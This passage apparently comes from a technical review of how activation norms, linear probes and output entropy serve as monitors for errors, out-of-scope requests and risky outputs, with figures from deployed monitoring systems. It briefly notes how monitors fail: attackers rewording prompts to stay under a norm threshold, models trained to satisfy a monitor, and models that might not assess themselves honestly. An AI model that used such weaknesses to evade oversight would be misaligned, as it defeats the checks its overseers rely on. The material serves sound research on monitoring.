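Roy and colleagues see a different advantage in probes, which can flag a question before the model has written anything. For Pythia-1.4B, the probe's AUROC was 0.663 just before the first answer token and 0.580 four tokens later. The drop was statistically significant in two of the seven models, but only in Pythia-1.4B after correction for testing several models. A norm is available equally early, but so is the entropy of the model's probabilities for the first token. An overseer can measure confidence in the complete answer only after the model has written it.

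The main advantage of norms over probes is that norms need no labels, but collecting labels may be only a small obstacle. Hussain and Kantarcioglu found that DRIFT and SAPLMA came close to their best performance on TruthfulQA with 250 labelled answers. On HaluBench, the best probe needed only about 20. However, the labels have to come from the task the probe will be used on. A DRIFT probe trained on HaluBench scored only 0.522 on RAGTruth and 0.595 on TruthfulQA. An overseer whose users keep bringing new kinds of task might have to collect labels repeatedly, so a signal that needs none would be more useful in that setting.

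### Requests outside the intended scope

A developer may want to detect requests outside the job a model was deployed to do, such as a question about cake recipes sent to a banking assistant. This is a form of out-of-distribution detection, and it can also matter for accuracy. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier finding that a model trained to summarize BBC articles often produced the summary "All images are copyrighted" when given articles from CNN.

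The detector tests used a model trained on BBC articles. The unfamiliar inputs came from four other sources: two collections of news articles, Reddit posts and casual conversations. The results below are averages over these four sources.

| Score | AUROC | Unfamiliar texts accepted at the 95% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of the summary | 0.638 | 63.2% |
| Output entropy | 0.793 | 56.3% |
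| Mahalanobis distance of the average input token | 0.884 | 39.7% |
| Attention pooling of the input tokens | 0.989 | 4.7% |

The output probabilities did worst. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the model's predictions are spread out even for a familiar article, because it can have many good summaries. Perplexity was more competitive on translation, which leaves less freedom. On English-to-French translation, it had an average AUROC of 0.723, compared with 0.715 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.774 for attention pooling, all measured on the output.

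Attention pooling did better because averaging hidden states across tokens can erase what makes a text unusual. In Hofmann and colleagues' toy example, each familiar text has one token near $(1, 1)$ and another near $(-1, -1)$, while each unfamiliar text has one near $(-1, 1)$ and another near $(1, -1)$. Both kinds of text average to about $(0, 0)$, so no detector that uses only the average can separate them. The norm would fail even without averaging, because all four tokens have a norm of about 1.41.

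Attention pooling replaces the plain average with a weighted one. It learns a vector $w$ and gives more weight to tokens that point the same way:

$$\bar z = \sum_t a_t z_t, \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{\beta\, z_t \cdot w}}{\sum_s e^{\beta\, z_s \cdot w}},$$

where $\beta$ controls how sharply the weights favour the best match. With $w = (1, 1)$ and $\beta = 1$, the two tokens of a familiar text get weights of 0.98 and 0.02, so the weighted average is about $(0.96, 0.96)$. The two tokens of an unfamiliar text match $w$ equally well, and their weighted average is still $(0, 0)$. The detector learns many such vectors from familiar texts alone, then measures how far a new text's weighted averages lie from the usual ones.

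A plain average of hidden states can still work well with a good model. Barkley and colleagues averaged the hidden states of Qwen3 models over each input and computed a Mahalanobis distance without class labels. On CLINC150, a collection of requests to a virtual assistant, the AUROC for detecting out-of-scope requests rose from 0.856 with the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.903 with the 4-billion-parameter one. On another test, which used film reviews as the familiar text, the AUROC was between 0.93 and 0.95. CLINC150 requests are mostly short and about one thing, so averaging obscures less than it would in a news article.

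The success of Mahalanobis distance is instructive because the distance is itself the squared length of a vector. With one mean $\mu$ and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all familiar requests, it can be written as

$$d(z) = \|\Sigma^{-1/2}(z - \mu)\|^2.$$

The squared norm is the squared Mahalanobis distance with $\mu$ set to zero and $\Sigma$ set to the identity matrix. Suppose the activations for familiar requests average $(20, 0)$, with uncorrelated axes and standard deviations of 10 along the first and 0.5 along the second. A request at $(20, 3)$ has a typical norm of 20.2, but it lies six standard deviations from the average along the second axis, so its squared Mahalanobis distance is 36. Estimating $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ requires a collection of familiar requests but no labels, so a developer who has such a collection has little reason to use the plain norm instead.

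Barkley and colleagues also show how such a detector could act before the model starts answering, by reading the prompt's hidden states. With Qwen3-4B, their more complex detector added 5.4 milliseconds of latency. It could also score a request token by token, although its scores were unstable after the first few tokens.

In *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, Shaheen and Mendelson (2026) used sparse autoencoders to characterize a model's intended domain. For each layer of Gemma-2, they averaged the autoencoder's features over the request, removed very common ones and kept the ten strongest. They then counted how often each feature in one layer appeared together with each feature in the next across in-scope requests. A new request gets a high score if its pairs of features were rare among the in-scope requests.

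When the familiar texts were posts from online discussion groups and the unfamiliar ones came from quite different sources, such as film reviews, the feature signatures had AUROCs of 0.92 to 0.99. A simpler method, which compares a text's probability under the original model with its probability under a copy fine-tuned on the domain, scored 0.99 or above. But when the task was to distinguish one news topic from the other three in the same collection, the simpler method scored only 0.73 to 0.82 with the 2-billion-parameter model, while the feature signatures scored 0.88 to 0.98. On CLINC150, the signatures scored only 0.74 with that model and 0.84 with the 9-billion-parameter one. Shaheen and Mendelson suspect that the autoencoder's features are too coarse to distinguish CLINC150's 150 kinds of request.

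The signatures record which features are strongest but not how strong they are, so their results come almost entirely from the direction of the hidden states. Shaheen and Mendelson suggest that including feature strength might improve the results, and leave this for future work. When they built signatures from the strongest raw activations instead of autoencoder features, with the same scoring method, the AUROC on news topics was 0.753 rather than 0.912.

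### What a probe uses and the norm discards

A linear probe's score, like a classifier's logit, depends on both the length of the hidden state and its angle to a weight vector $w$. The norm measures only the length. Suppose hidden states are $(3, 4)$ for correct answers and $(3, -4)$ for wrong ones. All of them have length 5, so the norm's AUROC is 0.5. A probe with $w = (0, 1)$ scores correct answers 4 and wrong answers $-4$, which separates them perfectly.

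The norm can also separate answers that a linear probe cannot. Suppose correct answers lie at $(3, 0)$, $(-3, 0)$, $(0, 3)$ and $(0, -3)$, and wrong answers lie in the same four directions at twice the distance. No linear probe can separate the two groups, because along every direction there are wrong answers on both sides of the correct ones, but the norm is 3 for every correct answer and 6 for every wrong one. A similar pattern could occur if many kinds of difficulty each lengthened the hidden state in their own direction. An overseer can easily allow for this by giving the probe the norm as an extra input. A nonlinear probe could learn the same pattern from the hidden state, but might need more labelled examples.

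The norm could also help when an overseer has no labels or familiar requests to learn from, as in the first hours after a new model's release. But output entropy would be an equally available alternative, and Zhang and colleagues found that the two are correlated.

### The missing comparison

None of these papers compares a plain norm with output entropy, log-probability and a trained probe on the same data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* (Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues, 2023) includes entropy, Mahalanobis distance and the norm of a gradient among its baselines for text, but no activation norm. *Trust in One Round* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses an activation norm as one of 70 features in a trained classifier. That norm is the length of the average token vector when BERT reads the question and answer, so it doesn't measure the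 activations of the model that wrote the answer.

A direct test would not be hard to run. An experimenter could have an open model answer several thousand factual questions, grade the answers and set aside those where the model declined to answer. For each remaining answer, the experimenter would record the average output entropy and log-probability, the number of tokens, and the average norm at each layer, excluding the coordinates that hold massive activations. The experimenter would then use some of the questions to train a linear probe on the same hidden states and to choose the norm's layer and sign, and compare the probe with the other measures on the rest.

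How much the norm adds to other signals would matter more than its AUROC alone. The experimenter could train one classifier on entropy, log-probability and length, and another on those three plus the norm. If the second did no better on new questions, the norm would fail the added-value condition for that task. Adding the norm to the probe's score would show whether it helps an overseer who already has labels. The experimenter should then test both classifiers on a different task without retraining, because the norm would make the second one worse if its correlation with the label changed sign.

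The test would need to be large, because any improvement is likely to be small. Suppose output entropy has an AUROC of 0.75 and the norm has 0.60. If both follow bell curves with equal spread and are independent among right answers and among wrong ones, the best combination of the two has an AUROC of 0.764, an improvement of 0.014. With 250 right and 250 wrong answers, as in HaluBench, an AUROC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.022, which is larger than the improvement. With 5,000 of each, the standard error would be about 0.005. Testing entropy alone and the combination on the same answers would give the difference between their AUROCs a smaller standard error than either AUROC has.

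## From a norm reading to a flag on a risky output

Even if the norm added information beyond output entropy and a probe, it would at best indicate uncertainty, while an overseer wants to prevent harm. To act on an unusual norm, the overseer has to infer that the model is uncertain, that its uncertainty makes an error likely, and that the error would do harm.

### Where the inference can fail

Each step has counterexamples. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop of a text can have an enormous norm even when the model assigns nearly all its probability to one next token. A model asked to name a prime number below 100 may spread its probability evenly over all 25 of them, giving an entropy of 4.6 bits, although every one of those answers is correct. When asked how many teaspoons of water Lake Geneva holds, a model may have an uncertain output distribution and give an answer that is wrong by a factor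 of ten without harming anyone.

Harm can also occur without any of the earlier signs. Suppose a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a two-year-old, and the model fluently recommends an adult dose. The subject is familiar and the wording ordinary, so the norm may be ordinary too. But familiarity with a subject does not guarantee correct answers. In *Readable but Not Controllable*, Vankadaru, Matthews and colleagues (2026) gave medical questions to four models of seven to eight billion parameters. The three with extra training on medical text got 45% to 57% of their answers wrong, compared with 21% for a general-purpose Llama model.

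Probes detected these errors before the models had written anything, with AUROCs of 0.77 to 0.86. Vankadaru and colleagues also measured each neuron's contribution relative to the norm of its block's output. This changed the AUROC by less than 0.003 in almost every case, so the norm probably contributed little to detection.

The signal weakens at each of the three steps from norm to harm. If the relations are linear and each quantity depends only on the one before it, the correlations multiply. Zhang, Ding and colleagues found a correlation of roughly 0.6 between the norm and output entropy. If the other two steps were as strong, the correlation between norm and harm would be $0.6^3 \approx 0.22$. With bell-curve distributions, the output with the larger norm would be more harmful in only 57% of pairs.

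*Technical primer* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes monitoring as a way to detect unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies as well as mistakes. An AI agent that copies a customer database to the wrong place may be completely confident in its plan, so an uncertainty signal could miss the action.

A separate detector could supply the missing information about harm. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* describes probes that recognise conversations in which significant harm is possible. They performed about as well as medium-sized language models while using roughly a millionth of the compute. An overseer could then multiply the chance of an error by the harm it would do, so that a 2% chance of a wrong dose might count for more than a 40% chance of a wrong quiz answer. The norm could help estimate only the chance of an error, so it would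 not help with attack code, which is harmful when it is correct.

### Rare risks and false alarms

Suppose a model produces a million outputs, of which 1,000 are risky, and the overseer sets a threshold that 1% of the harmless outputs exceed. That gives 9,990 false alarms. If the scores of risky and harmless outputs follow bell curves of equal spread, a detector with AUROC $A$ catches this share of the risky outputs:

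$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{2}\,\Phi^{-1}(A) - 2.33\right)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. The first term is the distance between the two averages, and 2.33 is the threshold's distance above the harmless average, both in standard deviations. For an AUROC of 0.70, the averages are 0.74 standard deviations apart and the detector catches 5.7% of the risky outputs.

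| AUROC | Risky outputs caught | Risky outputs missed | False alarms | Flags per risky output caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 57 | 943 | 9,990 | 176 |
| 0.90 | 304 | 696 | 9,990 | 34 |

At three minutes per flag, either detector would give human reviewers about 500 hours of work. With the weaker one, they would spend almost nine hours per risky output found, and they might stop reading carefully after a hundred false alarms in a row. The weaker detector is still better than a random sample of the same size, which would contain only about ten risky outputs. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the false alarms to 999, but the weaker detector would then catch only 9 risky outputs and the stronger one only 101.

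A weak detector is more useful as a quick first check that selects outputs for a stronger monitor that needs more compute. A false alarm then uses some computing time instead of a person's attention, so the overseer can set a looser threshold. Suppose the second monitor catches 90% of the risky outputs it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and its mistakes are independent of the first check's.

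| First check | Share of outputs passed to second monitor | Risky outputs caught in the end | False alarms in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC 0.70, 5% false alarms | 5% | 165 | 500 |
| AUROC 0.70, 20% false alarms | 20% | 414 | 1,998 |
| AUROC 0.90, 5% false alarms | 5% | 510 | 500 |
| AUROC 0.90, 20% false alarms | 20% | 751 | 1,998 |
| None | 100% | 900 | 9,990 |

The second monitor cannot catch a risky output that the first check doesn't send to it. With an AUROC of 0.70, the first check misses more than half of the risky outputs even when it sends a fifth of the traffic to the second monitor.

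A norm would also have to compete with other first checks that take little compute. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Anthropic uses with its Claude models. After each response, the system adds a short instruction for the model to assess whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should look at it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation and writes only a few more tokens.

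With false alarms limited to 1%, self-assessment on Claude Fable 5 caught 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as possibly harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. If it caught risky cases among the million outputs at the same 78% rate, it would find 780 of the 1,000, with the same 9,990 false alarms. A detector with bell-curve scores would need an AUROC of about 0.986 to match that. However, the 78% measures agreement with another classifier, and the method depends on the model assessing itself honestly. An activation reading does not depend on honest self-assessment, which is one reason to keep working on activation monitors.

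### Activation monitors in production

Several developers already run activation monitors, and their published accounts describe trained probes. Google DeepMind used the results of Kramár and colleagues when it deployed probes against cyberattack requests in Gemini. These probes read one layer from the middle of the model. The table compares two of them with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model that classifies the prompt. The first two columns of figures show false alarms and the rest show missed attacks.

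| Monitor | Ordinary coding prompts | Harmless security questions | Short attacks | Attacks in very long prompts | Attacks disguised as stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 1.05% | 11.4% | 13.7% | 99.1% | 47.6% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 8.6% | 6.1% | 20.7% |

The selected probe computes weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and takes the highest. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model. A combined system that called Flash only when the probe's score was inconclusive made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide. The system's thresholds came from a weighted error measure that counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

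Anthropic's first published system used separate language models to read the text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this system added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system, in which a linear probe reads Claude's activations at every layer while Claude writes. If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a classifier based on a small Claude model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

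This system ran on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025 but wasn't allowed to block anything. Out of every million exchanges, the probe escalated about 55,000, and the full system would have refused 500. The system's computing overhead was 3.5% of the previous generation's. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious vulnerability. The combination worked well partly because the probe and the text-based classifier tended to make different mistakes. These results don't show how many real attacks the system would miss, because measuring that would require labels for the traffic it would have let through.

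Other companies also use probes. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of the company's system for monitoring internal traffic. The later layers are a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and people, in that order. Anthropic uses probes to flag cyber misuse while Claude is responding, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's newest model excels at finding security vulnerabilities, but raises cybersecurity risks*.

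None of these accounts describes a monitor based on norms. Developers wouldn't switch from linear probes to norms to save compute, because a linear probe already uses almost none. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers of a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

### What to fix in advance

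An overseer has to choose the layer before looking at the test results, because otherwise a norm unrelated to errors can look useful by chance. With 250 right and 250 wrong answers, 32 independent layers and a free choice of sign, the best layer would typically have an AUROC of about 0.56 by chance. Real layers are correlated, so the effect would be smaller. The best layer for one model is also a poor guide to the best layer for another. In the four medical models, the probes worked best at layers 17, 14, 10 and 15.

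Which token to read depends on when the overseer wants to act. The norm at the last prompt token is available before the answer begins, while norms at the answer's tokens can reveal problems that start later. If the formatting at the end of each prompt changed, the last token would be different and the old threshold might no longer apply.

How a monitor combines readings across tokens is just as important. Kramár and colleagues hid short attacks in prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, and the linear probe that averaged over tokens missed almost all of them. Another probe, which took the highest value for each of its 20 learned directions, caught every attack in the long prompts but also flagged 82% of the harmless long prompts. Averages and maximums of norms would have the same problem with length.

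The threshold also depends on the reference data. Ha and Vo (2025), in *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, trained probes on the hidden states of Llama2-7B to predict whether its answers were right. On SWAG, a commonsense test, a probe trained on other SWAG questions had an AUROC of 0.78. A probe trained on the MMLU exam had an AUROC of only 0.55 on SWAG, and adding a reading-comprehension test to the training data did not help. For Mistral-7B, the drop was smaller, from 0.84 to 0.66. A norm has no learned weights, but its threshold and sign come from reference data, so they could fail similarly on a new task.

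A small shift in norms can make a threshold unreliable. Suppose the norms of harmless outputs average 200 with a standard deviation of 10, so a threshold of 223.3 gives 1% false alarms. If a model update lengthens every hidden state by 5%, the false-alarm rate rises to 10.3%, or about 103,000 per million harmless outputs. If the update shortens them by 5%, the rate falls to 0.02%. The second case is more dangerous because the monitor may miss risky outputs without anyone noticing. Neither change need affect the model's answers, since the final normalisation cancels the change in length. The overseer should therefore recalibrate the threshold after every update, even one that leaves accuracy unchanged.

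Changes in numerical precision require recalibration too. The largest number in float16, a common 16-bit format, is 65,504, so squaring an entry of 256 or more, such as the massive activation of 2,622 in LLaMA2-7B, overflows to infinity. Computing the norm in a 32-bit format avoids the overflow, but storing the model's weights at lower precision still changes the hidden states.

A new system prompt, the text that a developer places before every conversation, has a similar effect. Attention carries information from the prompt into later tokens, which can shift their norms even when the user's question is the same. The reference data should therefore include the system prompt that the model will use. Training a model to keep its norm low, or to satisfy any other monitor, can also make the signal uninformative.

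### Who can read the norm

Users of a closed model would need its developer to report norms along with the text, as some developers do with token probabilities. An attacker who saw these norms could try different wordings until one stayed below the threshold.

Reading a second model's activations can replace reading the main model's only for some purposes. Goodfire, an interpretability company, built probes for the Japanese company Rakuten that find personal information in text by reading the activations of a smaller "sidecar" model that runs alongside the main one. This makes sense because a name or an address is personal information whichever model processes it. Uncertainty depends on the model, since the sidecar may not have learned a fact that the main model has learned well. A large norm in the sidecar would at best show that the text was difficult for the sidecar.

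An overseer also can't learn from a flag how to repair an answer. Roy and colleagues tried to correct wrong answers by pushing hidden states along the direction their probes had found. They tested six strengths on seven models and corrected none of the answers. An overseer who receives a flag will usually have to check the answer against a source, send it to a stronger monitor or withhold it.

### Uses that ask less of the norm

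The norm is better suited to detecting malfunctions. Roy and colleagues had to guard against a software fault that would have silently returned zeros instead of the activations of Pythia-6.9B. A linear probe adds a constant $b$ to its weighted sum, so its score for a hidden state of zeros is always $b$. If $b$ is below the threshold, the monitor appears to work while it approves everything. A norm of zero would reveal the fault. An infinite norm, or one far outside the usual range for its layer, would reveal other faults. None of these checks requires the norm to track uncertainty.

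The norm could also help detect changes in traffic, which requires only averages over many inputs. An overseer could run a fixed set of a few hundred test prompts every day and track their norms alongside those of live traffic. If the norms of the test prompts change, someone has probably altered the model or the software. If only the norms of live traffic change, users are probably sending something new, such as another language, longer documents or a wave of automated requests. The overseer would then have to read a sample to learn what it is and whether it is dangerous.

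### A validation protocol

An overseer who still wants to flag individual outputs by their norms could test the idea as follows.

1. Define the risk and the response. For a medical assistant, a risky output might be dosage advice that a pharmacist would call dangerous, and a flag might send the answer to a stronger model. Two people should label each output without seeing its norm.

2. Choose the layer, tokens, sign and method of combining tokens on development data, along with any corrections for position, word frequency and length. Write these choices down before opening the test data.

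3. Set the threshold on at least 10,000 harmless outputs from current traffic. With that many, a false-alarm rate of 1% has a standard error of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.3 for 1,000 outputs.

4. Collect about 500 risky outputs for the test, enough to measure a catch rate of 30% with a standard error of two points. If one output in a thousand is risky, finding them by random sampling would mean labelling half a million, so most will have to come from incident reports and deliberate attacks. Such a collection favours harms that people already know how to find. Labelling a random sample of unflagged traffic gives some protection against this.

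5. Report results separately for harmful answers on familiar subjects, harmless answers to strange questions, and very long inputs. Kramár and colleagues separated their test data by type in this way, and an overall average would have hidden the failure on long prompts.

6. Compare the norm with output entropy, a trained probe and self-assessment at the same false-alarm rate. Then count the risky outputs that only the norm catches. Adding the norm to an existing monitor also adds flags, so lower the existing monitor's threshold until it raises as many extra flags by itself. The norm is worth keeping only if it finds more risky outputs than this simple change does, by a margin chosen before the test.

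7. Run the monitor on live traffic for a month without acting on its flags, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Repeat the third step after every change to the model, its numerical precision or its system prompt, and retest the catch rate on the saved risky examples before relying on the flags again.
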